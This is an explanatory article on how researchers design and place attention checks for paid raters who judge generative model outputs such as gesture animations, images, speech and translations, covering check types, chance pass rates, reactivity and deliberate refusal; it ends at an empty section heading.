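# Attention checks in crowdsourced human evaluation of generative AI outputs: design, placement and what pass rates reveal

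## Rating generated output with paid raters, and why attention is checked

Researchers pay members of the public to rate the images, speech, video, text and animation that generative models produce, because many automatic measures of quality agree poorly with what people see and hear. These raters usually work unsupervised, on their own computers, for a small fee, and some of them do not pay attention. To find out which, researchers place attention checks among the real rating items. An attention check has a known acceptable answer, which a rater who is watching or listening should get right.

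Much of the detailed evidence comes from gesture generation, where a model animates a 3D character to match recorded speech. In *Towards Reliable Human Evaluations in Gesture Generation*, Nagy, Voss and colleagues (2025) regard human assessment as the field's gold standard because it is unclear how automatic measures relate to human perception. Image generation has the same problem, but researchers there use human evaluation less often. For *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023) surveyed 37 text-to-image papers and found that 17 reported no human evaluation.

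### One session from start to finish

Jonell, Kucherenko and colleagues (2020), in *Can we trust online crowdworkers?*, ran a fairly ordinary session. Some of their raters came from Prolific, a website where researchers post studies and members of the public take part for pay. A Prolific rater first filled in a form about age, gender, employment and education, then read the instructions and worked through five training trials, whose videos did not come up again. (A trial is one judgement screen. The video, clip, image or text that the rater judges is the stimulus, and everything one rater does in one sitting is the session.)

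After the training, each rater completed 21 trials, six of which were attention checks. Each trial showed two videos side by side, about ten seconds long, in which the same character spoke the same words with different gestures. The rater could replay either video. Asked "In which video are the character's movements most human-like?", the rater chose the left video, the right video or "no difference", or pressed a button to report a video as broken. The session ended with a few more questions about the rater. It took around 20 minutes and paid $9.40, more than half of which was a bonus for passing most of the attention checks that had a message in the picture or sound.

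Other studies prepare raters differently, and session length varies widely. Milkin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptually Grounded and Semantics-Aware Evaluation for Holistic Co-Speech Gesture Generation*, gave raters a plain-language definition of every quality they scored, then two practice questions and one practice attention question, and locked the rating buttons until the clip ended. Deichler, Dabral and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Spatially Grounded Gesture Generation*, asked for 23 ratings plus two attention checks, which took a median of 5.5 minutes and paid £1.25. Kucherenko, Woo and colleagues (2023) describe a much longer session in *The GENEA Challenge 2023*. GENEA is a series of contests in which teams build gesture models from the same data and paid raters judge the results. Raters received £6 for a session with 80 videos, and the median rater in the human-likeness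 study needed about 25 minutes.

*Reality Check* (2026), a study of how a character's face affects judgements of its gestures, used filters to recruit participants on Prolific. They had to live in one of six English-speaking countries, have completed at least 100 studies and have an approval rate (the share of their past submissions that researchers accepted) of at least 90%.

The older evidence comes largely from a different platform, Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk). The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) describes it as a marketplace that paid people a few cents at a time for work that computers could not do. MTurk had more workers than Prolific but gave researchers less control over who took part. It closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026), so its pass rates come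 from a pool of raters that researchers can no longer recruit from.

### Scoring one stimulus, or choosing between two

In a typical scoring task, the rater sees one stimulus and scores it from 1 to 5. A model's mean opinion score (MOS) is the average of all the scores its outputs receive. In the study by Deichler and colleagues, 62 raters scored how natural pointing gestures looked. Two models received a MOS of 3.11 and 2.95, while motion capture, the recorded movement of a real person transferred to the same character, received 3.58. Kucherenko and colleagues instead showed raters eight videos at once, each with a slider from 0 to 100. The slider was divided into five intervals with the labels of the MOS scale, from "Bad" to "Excellent".

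In a preference task, the rater sees two stimuli and picks the better one. Some studies, such as *RoboGesture* (2026) on humanoid robot gestures, require a choice, while others allow ties. The current GENEA-style protocol, described in the supplement to *Towards Reliable Human Evaluations in Gesture Generation* (2026), has five options, from "Left clearly better" through "They are equal" to "Right clearly better". The researchers count a clear preference as two wins, a slight one as one win and a tie as half a win for each side. They then fit Elo ratings, as in chess, where a model rated 200 points above another has a 76% chance of beating it.

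Researchers disagree about whether raters should score outputs or compare them in pairs. Otani and colleagues acknowledge that comparing is easier for raters and gives more consistent answers, but they chose scoring for two reasons. A model can win a comparison only because the other model is weak, and comparisons with current models are of little use once the field has advanced. Nagy and colleagues chose pairwise comparison, mainly to reduce the raters' work and increase agreement between them.

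### An opinion has no answer key

A rating of generated output is an opinion, so researchers can't find careless workers by marking their answers, as they could if the job were to count the cars in a photograph. Jonell and colleagues point out that perceptual studies may have no right or wrong answers, which makes attentiveness harder to prove than it is with text. None of the obvious ways to look for carelessness in the ratings themselves works well.

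Raters who score real human recordings below a model's output may still be paying attention. *Evaluating gesture generation in a large-scale open challenge* (Kucherenko, 2023) reports that raters in the 2022 GENEA Challenge judged some synthetic motion significantly more human-like than motion capture. In the study by Deichler and colleagues, the captured motion averaged 3.58 out of 5, so many attentive raters must have given it a 3 or less.

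Raters who disagree with the others may be inattentive, but agreement depends on much besides attention. It is usually measured with the intraclass correlation (ICC), roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from differences between the stimuli rather than from differences between raters or chance. The ICC is near 1 when ratings of the same stimulus agree closely and near 0 when they do not. Otani and colleagues had raters judge 200 images with two versions of the questions, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure on which 0 means no better than chance. With vague labels, alpha was 0.18 for how real the image looked and 0.07 for how well it matched its caption. With more specific questions and labels, it rose to 0.39 and 0.26. The platform, pay and recruitment filters were the same, so much of the earlier disagreement probably came from the questions.

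Checking whether raters agree with themselves doesn't help much either. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of recommender systems in which 65% of users changed their rating when they rated the same item again after a short interval. People rate very good and very bad items more consistently than those in between, and a lot of generated output now falls in between.

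Raters who pay attention can still give scores that make them look inattentive. In the first GENEA Challenge, in 2020, the organisers asked raters to judge how well gestures suited the speech and to ignore how human-like they were. Nagy and colleagues write that models with attractive motion still scored fairly well, including models whose motion did not depend on the speech, and that scores for suitability and human-likeness correlated at over 0.5. The raters probably listened but could not separate the two judgements, although their scores alone could suggest that they had the sound off.

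So researchers need a separate item whose answer they know. This is worth the effort because careless ratings add noise and also shrink the measured differences between models. If a share c of raters choose at random in a preference task, and the rest prefer model A with probability p, model A's observed share is (1 − c)p + c/2. With a fifth of raters choosing at random, a true preference of 70% shows up as 66%. A study can therefore report that two models are equally good when one is clearly better.

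Something like this may have happened in a pilot by Otani and colleagues. When they admitted experienced MTurk workers from any country, the workers spent a median of 12 seconds per item and rated real photographs 0.97 points higher than generated images on a five-point scale for how real an image looked. When they also required workers to be in an English-speaking country, the median time rose to 16 seconds and the gap to 1.60 points. The researchers suspect that the faster group was inattentive, but poor English could also explain some of the difference, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone.

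### Where the idea came from

Survey researchers had the same worry earlier. Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009), in *Instructional manipulation checks*, drew on the theory of satisficing, which holds that people who find a questionnaire laborious take the first acceptable answer instead of looking for the best one. The researchers suspected that such people often skip the instructions, so they wrote a question to test this. It looked like the questions around it, but its text told respondents to ignore the answer options and confirm in another way that they had read it. Of 213 people at New York University, 46% failed.

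The same people had already said what they would pay for a cold soda on the beach. Half of them read that it came from a fancy resort and half from a run-down grocery store. Those who passed the check offered $3.04 for the resort soda and $2.05 for the grocery store soda, while those who failed showed no reliable difference and gave far more scattered answers. The contrast between the two groups was not itself statistically significant. In a second experiment, people who failed had to retry the check until they passed before pricing the soda. They offered $3.23 and $2.13, much like everyone else, which suggests that the people who failed the first time had not been reading.

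Oppenheimer and colleagues explicitly assumed that someone who fails the check also fails to read the other instructions. That is plausible in a survey, where the check and the questions are both text. But a person rating video or speech can read all the instructions and then look away from the screen, so many researchers who adapted the check for perceptual tests put it inside the stimulus. Jonell and colleagues, for example, added a written message or a synthetic voice to some of their videos that told the rater to report the video as broken.

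### What a failed check can mean

A rater passes an attention check by giving a response that the researchers accept, and fails it by giving any other. Researchers intend the checks to catch careless raters, who click through without watching or listening, but there are at least four other causes of failure.

Raters can give wrong answers because they honestly misunderstand the question. Elangovan and colleagues use an example from image labelling, "Is there a dog in this image?", where a worker may be unsure whether the dog has to be a real animal or whether a wolf counts. For *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which collected opinions on how harmful generated images are, researchers reviewed failed checks by hand to see whether the mistake was reasonable, for instance because the rater had answered "Unsure" or left a comment explaining the choice.

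Equipment problems can also make an attentive rater fail a check, for example when muted sound keeps them from hearing a spoken instruction. Deichler and colleagues lost 16 trials to loading errors in a study where every rater passed both checks. The protocol in *Towards Reliable Human Evaluations in Gesture Generation* lets a rater skip up to three screens because of such faults. A fourth skip ends the session, and the researchers then decide manually whether to pay the rater.

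Fatigue is harder to separate from carelessness, since a tired rater has also stopped paying attention, but it is little evidence that the ratings from the first half of the session are unreliable. *RoboGesture* limited each rater to 40 comparisons to reduce fatigue.

Some raters also commit fraud by misrepresenting who they are. Otani and colleagues note that raters commonly use VPNs, software that disguises a computer's location, and that these easily defeat location filters. A rater who gets in this way may fail an attention check because they cannot follow the English, or may watch carefully and pass every check.

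Each of these can appear in the data as one wrong response, so researchers cannot tell them apart from a single failed check. Repeated failures, very short times per item or a rater's own comment can help. Prolific's rules do not let researchers reject a rater over one failure.

Dropping raters can result in a false exclusion, which removes someone who was paying attention, or leave a missed careless rater, who wasn't paying attention but passed and whose ratings stay in the data. Some careless raters pass by luck, since a person who clicks at random among five options will pass a given check one time in five. Habitually giving the same answer can be a more reliable way to pass. In the safety study, the expected answer to five check items was "Not at all harmful", so a rater who chose that answer for everything would have passed all five, and the researchers had to flag separately anyone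 who picked "Not harmful" more than 35 times.

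## Kinds of attention check and how each is built

Researchers build attention checks in six main ways. Some checks contain an instruction for the rater to follow. Others look like ordinary items, and the rater passes or fails based on the score they give. The type of check affects which raters get caught. For example, a written instruction in the middle of a video will catch someone who has switched to another browser tab, but a rater can follow it without comparing anything.

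The six kinds can be compared by how often a careless rater would pass them. The chance pass rate is the share of checks a rater would pass by clicking each available answer equally often. It is easy to calculate, but it doesn't account for careless raters who give the same answer every time.

### Instructions inside the stimulus

An explicit-instruction check is a stimulus that contains a written or spoken instruction to give a particular response. Speech researchers call it a trapping question. Raters pass if they give the response specified in the instruction.

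*A Large, Crowdsourced Evaluation of Gesture Generation Systems on Common Data* (Kucherenko, Jonell and colleagues, 2021) describes the attention checks that the GENEA organisers built for their first challenge, in 2020. As in the 2023 challenge, raters scored up to eight videos at once on sliders from 0 to 100. For some checks, the organisers laid a brief text message over the moving character in one of the videos: "Attention! Please rate this video XX", where XX was a number from 5 to 95. In others, a synthetic voice spoke the message in place of the character's speech. Raters passed by setting that video's slider to within 3 points of the number.

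The tolerance allows for attentive raters who can't place a slider exactly, and it adds little to a careless rater's chance of passing. Seven of the 101 slider positions are acceptable, so a rater who places the slider at random passes about 7% of the time. About one in 3,000 such raters would pass three of these checks in a row.

The organisers left out 13 to 19 and the multiples of ten from 30 to 90 from the range because each number in one set sounds like one in the other, from "thirteen" and "thirty" to "nineteen" and "ninety". A rater who listened but heard 13 as 30 would miss by 17 points, far outside the tolerance. Removing only one number from each pair would not have solved this, since a rater could still hear a spoken "thirty" as "thirteen". Removing both leaves 77 numbers.

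In one of the two studies in that challenge, raters judged how human-like the motion looked, and all the videos were silent so that speech could not influence the scores. The attention checks therefore used text only. A spoken instruction would have been the only sound in the session, and even attentive raters would have missed it if their speakers were off. In the other study, raters judged how well the gestures suited the speech. They had to both watch and listen, so each had to pass one written check and two spoken ones.

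Kucherenko reports that in the 2022 challenge, the message appeared only after the video had been playing for a few seconds, so someone who watched only the opening would probably miss it. Half of the 2022 studies asked raters for a preference between two videos and had no sliders. In those studies, the message told raters to report the video as broken, and they passed by clicking a button with that label.

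A careless rater could use the report button to skip any trial without answering, so the organisers kept it inactive for the first five seconds of each page and removed anyone who pressed it more than three times on ordinary pages. This limit was unlikely to remove honest raters, since only about 1.6 videos in 1,000 failed to load. It also catches most people who would otherwise pass by luck. A rater who chose at random among the three answers and the report button would pass a quarter of the checks, but would also report about nine of the 36 ordinary pages as broken.

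When the message asks for one of the ordinary answers, the chance of passing by guessing depends on how many answers there are. Mehta, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave raters five options instead of the three used in earlier preference studies in *Diff-TTSG*, a paper on generating speech and gesture together. They wanted more information from each response, but note that the change also makes checks harder to pass by chance. Each rater was given four checks and could fail one, so someone answering at random would pass 11% of the time with three options and just under 3% of the time with five. The researchers also matched the checks to the material, using spoken instructions in audio-only clips, text overlays in silent video, and an equal mix of the two in video with sound.

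*Multi-Dimensional Speech Quality Assessment in Crowdsourcing* (Naderi, Cutler and Ristea, 2023) uses the same idea for recorded speech. Raters score each clip from 1 to 5 on seven scales, such as noisiness and loudness. In a trapping question, a synthetic voice over an ordinary clip tells the rater to choose either the best or the worst answer on every scale. Someone clicking at random would get all seven right about once in 78,000 attempts. But a rater who gives top marks to everything passes every trap where the best answer is correct, so a session also needs some traps where the worst answer is correct.

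Careless raters can also pass if the instruction is too easy to find. In the user study for *GestureDiffuCLIP* (2023), a gesture model, raters watched two ten-second videos one after the other. The check was an instruction to select the rightmost option, which appeared between the videos but also stayed below them for the whole trial. A rater could read it there and follow it without watching either video. Someone who always clicked the rightmost option would pass without reading anything.

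Even in the GENEA version, passing shows only that the rater was looking or listening when the message came. A rater who half-watches for large letters, or half-listens for a robotic voice, can pass every check while paying little attention to the gestures.

Attentive raters can fail because they set the wrong slider on a page with eight of them. If the study lets raters respond before the clip ends, they may also answer before the message appears, because four seconds can be enough to see that a character moves like a puppet.

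### Stimuli spoiled on purpose

In a degraded-stimulus check, researchers degrade a stimulus so badly that an attentive rater should report it or give it a low score. The stimulus contains no instruction to do so.

The user studies for *Gesticulator* (2020), another gesture model, relied largely on checks of this kind. Each rater compared 26 pairs of videos, including six attention checks. In four of the six, the researchers heavily distorted either the sound or the picture of one randomly chosen video. They had asked raters to report any pair with such problems, and a rater passed by doing so.

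Unlike with a written instruction, a rater can't pass this kind of check by scanning for the word "Attention". But the rater has to decide what counts as a problem. If the sound crackles badly in one video and the question is which character moves more like a human, an attentive rater may well answer the question instead of reporting a fault. Jonell and colleagues, who tested two versions of the same gesture model, replaced these checks with explicit instructions. They think the unannounced distortions probably made more people fail, and may have frustrated raters enough to reduce their interest in the task. They also paid their own raters about three times as much per hour, so their results can't show how much the type of check contributed.

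How often a careless rater passes by chance depends on the response the check requires. If raters must click a report button instead of choosing one of three answers, a rater who clicks all four options equally often would pass one check in four. A more typical careless rater always chooses an answer and so passes none. If the check requires a low score, and both 1 and 2 are acceptable on a five-point scale, a rater who clicks at random passes 40% of the time and one who scores everything low always passes.

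A distorted soundtrack is also hard to miss, even for a rater who is looking at something else, so passing this check is poor evidence that the rater was watching.

### The same stimulus twice in one trial

An identical-pair check shows the same stimulus twice in a comparison trial. The expected answer is "no difference", so researchers can use the check only in studies that allow ties. It takes almost no work to build and looks like the trials around it. Each rater in the study by Jonell and colleagues saw two of these pairs, made from videos that appeared nowhere else in the session.

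When an identical-pair check has three possible answers, a rater who clicks at random passes one check in three and passes two checks in a row one time in nine, which is weak protection. Five options, as in the current GENEA-style protocol, lower these odds to one in five and one in 25 if researchers accept only an exact tie. If they also accept a slight preference for either side, a random clicker passes a single check three times in five. A rater who always answers "no difference" passes every identical-pair check.

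Attentive raters often fail the identical-pair check. In the study by Jonell and colleagues, many people who followed every instruction in the videos went on to fail at least one identical pair. They had evidently been watching and listening, so carelessness can't fully explain the failures.

Part of the reason is probably that the task leads raters to expect a difference. They were asked which video was more human-like, and in all 15 real trials the two videos showed different gestures. After several of these, a conscientious rater who sees no difference may assume they have missed it, look harder and settle on something. The two videos also played independently, so the rater had to compare one ten-second clip with the memory of another, or watch both at once while they were out of step. Either could make identical gestures look slightly different.

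The wording could remove some of this pressure. Naderi and colleagues use identical pairs to test whether a listener's headphones can reproduce high frequencies. The listener hears five samples, each in two parts separated by a beep, and says whether the parts have the same or different quality. In three samples, the second part has added noise at frequencies that some devices can't play. In the other two, the parts are identical. "Same" is clearly a normal answer here, because the question offers it on equal terms and it is correct for two of the five samples. An identical-pair check with a similar question would probably fail fewer attentive raters, although with only two answers a random clicker would pass half the time.

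### Items of known quality

A gold stimulus is an ordinary-looking item whose quality is known to be very high or very low, so only a narrow range of ratings is acceptable. Raters score it like any other item. A low-quality gold stimulus is about as bad as the worst real items, whereas the stimulus in a degraded-stimulus check is bad enough to look or sound broken.

Naderi and colleagues mix the speech clips they want scored with gold clips, which they already know to be excellent or bad on a given scale. A rater passes by scoring the gold clips close to the known answers. If "close" means within one point, two of the five answers on each scale are acceptable. A rater who clicks at random then has a 40% chance of passing on one scale and about a one in 600 chance of passing on all seven.

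The researchers found that the gold clips that best expose inattentive raters have a strong fault on one scale and clearly no fault on another, probably because no single answer fits both. For a clip with loud hiss and no echo, the acceptable answers are 1 or 2 for noise and 4 or 5 for reverberation. A rater who gives top marks throughout fails on noise, one who gives bottom marks throughout fails on reverberation, and one who always clicks 3 fails on both. If the clip were excellent in every way, the rater who gives top marks throughout would pass. The safety study had the same weakness, because all five of its check items had "Not at all harmful" as the expected answer.

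Gold stimuli are unreliable attention checks when the supposedly known answer is open to dispute. Expert listeners who scored clips for Naderi and colleagues agreed poorly about reverberation (an ICC of 0.26) and coloration (0.27), a distortion of the balance between high and low frequencies that can make a voice sound thin or muffled. An attentive rater whose score differs from the gold answer on one of these scales may be hearing what some of the experts heard.

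Poor hearing or cheap equipment can also cause an attentive listener to fail, so Naderi and colleagues try to rule these out before the ratings begin. They test the listener's hearing with spoken digits and run the headphone test described above. To check that the room and device are suitable, they have the listener pick the better of two sounds four times. The listener then practises on seven clips and gets immediate feedback. These steps make a later failure on a gold clip easier to interpret, though they don't measure attention themselves.

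Gesture researchers have more trouble finding gold stimuli than speech researchers do. A clean recording of a voice is plainly better than a noisy one, but the best available gesture material is motion capture, which attentive raters often score well below the top. Kucherenko and colleagues report that its median score for human-likeness in the 2020 challenge was 72 out of 100. The organisers of the 2022 challenge did not require raters to give the best motion 100, since real motion may not look perfectly natural on a virtual character. The lack of a reliable top score may be one reason the field relies so heavily on written and spoken instructions.

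### Repeated items

A repeated item is a stimulus that the rater sees twice in one session. The rater passes by scoring it about the same both times. The check needs no answer key, so researchers can use it for any kind of output.

*Generative Action Tell-Tales* (Thomas, Lim and colleagues, 2025) used repeated videos to screen people who rated AI-generated videos of human actions such as push-ups and hula hooping. Each rater saw 30 videos, five of them duplicated, and used a ten-point scale to score how well each video showed the intended action and how smooth and physically plausible the motion was. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of each person's scores for the repeated videos and kept those within the 95th percentile, which reduced the number of raters from 246 to 207. A single cut at that percentile would have removed only about 12 people, so the researchers presumably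 applied it more than once, perhaps to each question or repeated video.

When a check repeats an item, a random clicker's chance of passing depends on the scale and on how far apart the two scores may be. If they may differ by one point, a random clicker passes 52% of the time on a five-point scale and 28% on a ten-point scale. Requiring all five of five repeated items to match within a point on a ten-point scale would stop nearly everyone who clicks at random.

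Repeated videos alone don't catch a rater who gives every video a 7, because that rater's scores on the repeats have a standard deviation of zero and look perfectly consistent. Thomas and colleagues had a later filter that would catch such a rater, because they also dropped people whose scores correlated too weakly with everyone else's.

Honest raters change their minds, especially about mediocre items, so a rater who gets mediocre repeats is more likely to fail. Some of the change may come from learning. A person who scores a video early in the session, before seeing how bad the others can be, has a good reason to score it higher the second time.

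#### Adding damaged copies

Machine translation researchers can fix the main weakness of repeats by combining them with damaged copies. For example, in *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (Haq, Castilho and Graham, 2025), raters read an English reference translation, then read or listened to a machine's version and moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how well it expressed the same meaning. One job contained 100 translations, of which about 80 were ordinary machine output and about 20 were control items made by copying some of that output.

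The control items were either "ask_again" items, which were exact copies, or "bad_reference" items, which were copies in which the researchers had replaced randomly chosen words. For the listening condition, they replaced the words before converting the text to speech. Raters could not return to earlier translations, so they couldn't look up their first score and enter it again.

A reliable rater should give an exact copy about the same score as the original and a damaged copy a much lower one. To test this, the researchers calculate the change in score between each original and its copy, then use the Wilcoxon rank-sum test to compare the changes for damaged copies with those for exact copies. The test ranks all the changes together and uses only the ranks, not the sizes, to calculate p, the probability of seeing the two types at least this well separated if damage made no difference to the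 rater's scores. The rater passes if p is below 0.05.

The scores in this table are invented, and a real job would have more control items. Each number is the first score minus the second, so a translation that went from 72 to 68 counts as a drop of 4. A negative number means the score went up. The p-values are for the one-sided test, which counts only larger drops for damaged copies as evidence of reliability.

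| Invented rater | Drops on five exact copies | Drops on five damaged copies | p | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 4, −5, 2, −7, 3 | 37, 21, 36, 6, 40 | 0.004 | Pass |
| Attentive but changeable | 15, −20, 8, −12, 25 | 30, 10, 22, 5, 35 | 0.11 | Fail |
| Clicks at random | 41, −65, 14, 78, −25 | −30, 59, −21, 19, −37 | 0.65 | Fail |
| Gives everything 70 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | Fail |

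The steady rater's scores dropped more for every damaged copy than for any exact copy. Five damaged copies can be placed among ten ranks in 252 ways, and only one puts all five at the top, so p is 1/252, or 0.004.

A rater who gives everything 70 would pass a test based on repeats alone but always fails this one, because their scores don't fall when the translation gets worse. A random clicker's scores don't respond to damage either. The test is designed so that about 5% of random clickers pass. That rate applies to the whole set of control items, not to each one.

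The changeable rater is a false exclusion. This person lowered the damaged copies by 20 points on average and the exact copies by only 3, so they clearly noticed the damage, but their scores vary too much for five pairs of each type to prove it. With twice as many pairs and the same pattern, p would fall to about 0.03 and they would pass. (Haq and colleagues write that the difference should be smaller for damaged pairs than for repeated ones. That agrees with the table if they subtract the first score from the second, which turns a drop into a negative number.)

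An attentive rater can also fail because the damage is too mild, for example when a changed word in a long sentence barely affects the meaning. A harsh rater who gave the original only 10 can't score the damaged copy much lower. Some less careful raters will pass because a sentence with random words in it usually reads badly on its own. They could mark it down without looking at the reference translation, even though the task was to compare the two.

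Before accepting or rejecting a job, Haq and colleagues considered the statistical test alongside each worker's average score changes. They also looked for very short completion times, sliders that never moved and identical ratings throughout. Only about a fifth of their workers met the statistical criterion, so the details of the test greatly affect which workers remain in the data.

### Questions about the content

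A content question asks what someone said or did in the stimulus the rater has just judged. The rater passes by choosing the right answer.

Two gesture studies from 2026 use content questions as attention checks. For *DuoGesture*, a gesture model, Prolific raters watched 35-second clips of a character talking about one of six topics. They scored the movement for naturalness, variety and fit with the speech, and the attention check tested whether they had understood what the character was talking about. Milkin and colleagues split their raters into two groups. One group watched clips with sound and judged the timing of the gestures and their match with the words, and its attention checks were questions about the speech in the clip they had just seen. The other group watched muted clips, so its checks were instructions to give a particular response.

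The chance pass rate is one divided by the number of answers, so a rater who clicks at random passes a four-answer question a quarter of the time. The pass rate from guessing can be higher, because a rater can sometimes rule out answers that sound unlikely. Questions about the general topic are also easier to guess than questions about a detail, particularly when the same few topics recur.

A content question is harder to prepare for than an on-screen instruction because it appears after the clip ends, when it is too late to start paying attention. Milkin and colleagues warned the group with sound that such questions would come and asked them to listen carefully, but these raters didn't know which words would matter. The locked rating buttons ensured that the clip played, and a correct answer gave some evidence that the rater had heard it.

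A correct answer about the speech doesn't show that the rater looked at the screen. Someone who plays the clip in the background, listens to it and then clicks a random score for the gestures can pass every question about the speech. An attentive rater who concentrates on the character's hands, as the task requires, may fail because they can't remember a detail of what the character said.

A question about the gestures would be closer to what the rater is judging, but it is hard to write one with a single correct answer. Milkin and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to describe individual gestures and interpret their meaning for another part of their project. When they checked a sample by hand, they judged 75% of the descriptions correct. With that error rate in an answer key, many raters who had watched closely would fail the check.

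## Whether checks that resemble the task leave the ratings unchanged

An attention check is meant to protect the ratings, but it interrupts the task and might change how the rater answers afterwards. Such a change is called reactivity.

Jonell and colleagues tried to keep attention checks from changing the ratings by making them look like real trials. Each check showed two videos on the usual screen, and raters could answer it with a button that was there in every other trial. The argument for this design is that raters who see an item that looks out of place realize they are being tested and answer differently, so a check should use the same screen, type of stimulus and response controls as a real trial.

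The conclusion also depends on an assumption that Jonell and colleagues don't state: raters either won't recognise a check with familiar controls or won't be affected if they do.

### Where the rule comes from

Jonell and colleagues support the rule by citing *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* by Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018), which is mostly about manipulation checks rather than attention checks. A manipulation check measures whether an experimental treatment worked. For instance, researchers may show people a frightening film and ask how afraid they feel before measuring the effects of fear. Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez argue that asking the question can change those effects. In one experiment they describe, sadness lowered people's life satisfaction, but not when researchers first asked how they were feeling. Describing the sadness apparently led people to connect it with its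 real cause.

The citation is partly justified, because Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez treat attention checks as one kind of manipulation check and write that "the problem is the same". Someone who has just passed a trick question may be wary, annoyed or distracted. But their case against attention checks rests on this reasoning and one earlier set of experiments, and they did not compare checks that resemble the task with checks that don't. They come closest to the resemblance principle when they advise that a measure stands out less if it makes sense to participants as part of the study.

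### Whether raters notice

Raters who pass an explicit-instruction check by following the instruction must realise that the researchers planted it. For example, a rater who obeys a voice telling them to report a video as broken knows that the message is a check, whatever buttons are on the screen. However, raters may never recognise a gold stimulus or an identical pair as a check.

Kung, Kwok and Brown (2018) point out in *Are Attention Check Questions a Threat to Scale Validity?* that people who miss a check's instruction can't react to it. Any reaction would therefore come from careful people, whose answers the researchers keep. A larger sample reduces random noise from careless answers, but it doesn't reduce a shift that all the careful raters share.

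Many online raters probably expect attention checks already. Jonell and colleagues cite research showing that online workers look out for them, and therefore described their bonus vaguely, as a payment for finishing the study "successfully", though experienced workers may have guessed what that meant. If raters expect checks, they learn less from seeing one, which weakens the argument.

### Whether noticing changes the answers

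The best evidence that a check can change how people answer later questions comes from Hauser and Schwarz, in *It's a Trap! Instructional Manipulation Checks Prompt Systematic Thinking on "Tricky" Tasks* (2015). They used a question about which sports people play, preceded by an instruction to ignore it and type a set phrase instead. Everyone in the first experiment took this check and a short maths test, and only the order varied (Wadley, *Online survey researchers should be cautious with trick questions*, 2015).

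People do better on the maths test if they question their first answer. One problem is to work out how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. Many people say 100 minutes, but each machine makes one widget in 5 minutes, so the answer is 5 minutes. People who had already seen the attention check scored higher on the test. In a second experiment, people who had seen the check also did better on a different reasoning task. Hauser told Wadley that people think harder after a check because they want to avoid being tricked again.

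This check looked like an ordinary survey question until someone read the instructions closely. In Hauser and Schwarz's explanation, the disguise contributed to the effect because people learned from it that an innocent-looking question may be a trap. Raters who discover a check that looks like a real trial may likewise become more suspicious of the real trials, which is a problem for the resemblance principle.

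Kung and colleagues looked for the same effect in ordinary ratings. In their first study, 451 MTurk workers rated themselves from 1 to 7 on 24 statements about their behaviour at work, such as "Helps others who have been absent". For some of them, the list also included two items telling them to select a particular number. The average rating was 5.64 with these checks and 5.54 without, not a significant difference. In the second study, with 365 people, some workers answered a trick question before rating the same 24 statements. The two groups' averages were 5.33 and 5.29.

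The researchers also found that the statements measured the same traits in the same way in both conditions, except for one of the 24 statements in the first study, whose baseline score differed. Jonell and colleagues cite this work as evidence that checks are harmless in "several classical experiments", but it covers only one workplace questionnaire.

These null results don't rule out an effect large enough to matter when comparing generative models. If the groups in the first study were about equal in size, its data are compatible with anything from no effect to a rise of about 0.2 points. The two gesture models in the study by Deichler and colleagues were only 0.16 points apart, on a shorter scale. The comparison by Kung and colleagues was also slightly uneven, because they dropped 21 people who failed the checks, while nobody in the control condition could fail. They found the same pattern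 with those people included.

If a check raised every model's scores by the same amount, it wouldn't change which model scored highest. It would mislead researchers only if it affected one model's scores more than another's, for instance by making raters look harder and spot small faults that only one model has. A questionnaire about work can't show whether that happens.

In *Prior Exposure to Instructional Manipulation Checks does not Attenuate Survey Context Effects*, Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues (2016) tested how far the effect extends by putting a trick question before or after survey questions whose answers depend on context. For example, they asked people whether they supported a fictitious "Data Sharing Act". Just before this, some people answered a question about Google giving users control of their data, and others answered one about the US government collecting private emails.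 The researchers expected the first group to be more favourable towards the Act.

Across the two surveys (the first had 798 participants), these context effects were about the same size whether the check came first or last. The researchers had at least an 82% chance of detecting a change of 0.3 standard deviations. Gummer, Roßmann and Silber also reported in 2021 that just seeing an item with a plain instruction neither improved nor worsened people's answers to the rest of a survey.

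The studies may therefore disagree mostly because their tasks differed. Checks improved answers to questions that look tricky and have a correct answer, but had no measurable effect on ordinary survey questions. Rating generated output asks for an opinion, as a survey does, but choosing between two nearly identical animations could easily feel like a puzzle. Kung and colleagues suspect that checks would have more effect on complex or ambiguous items than on the statements they used, many of which describe concrete actions. The question "Which video is more human-like?" is much more ambiguous than a statement about taking extra breaks.

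Even if a check makes raters more careful, researchers may not mind. Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues write that this depends on whether researchers want the most careful answers possible or spontaneous ones. An engineer looking for faults in synthetic speech would probably welcome the extra care, but someone studying how a virtual character strikes a casual viewer might not.

### Raters who notice and refuse

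Some people understand a check and fail it on purpose. Silber, Roßmann and Gummer (2022), in *The Issue of Noncompliance in Attention Check Questions*, studied this in two web surveys. Most people passed and most understood why researchers use checks, but some found them controlling or annoying. Of those who failed, 61% seem to have done so deliberately. The second survey varied the explanation given with the check, and more people passed when they got a comprehensible reason for it.

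A rater who refuses on purpose must have read or heard the instruction, so removing that rater is a false exclusion. The 61% probably doesn't carry over to paid rating, where raters can lose money by refusing, as the online raters could in the study by Jonell and colleagues. Still, a conscientious rater may dislike being told to report a video that plays properly or to give a score they don't believe.

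Some researchers leave checks out for this reason. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with people on questions about what characters in a story think other characters believe. It cited Silber and colleagues on deliberate refusal, and another study which found that checks exclude too many young and less educated people. Each of the 29,259 participants judged one statement as true or false, and the survey company removed people who answered an open question with nonsense. That filter would miss anyone who guessed "true" and then wrote a sensible sentence.

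### Speech ratings with and without checks

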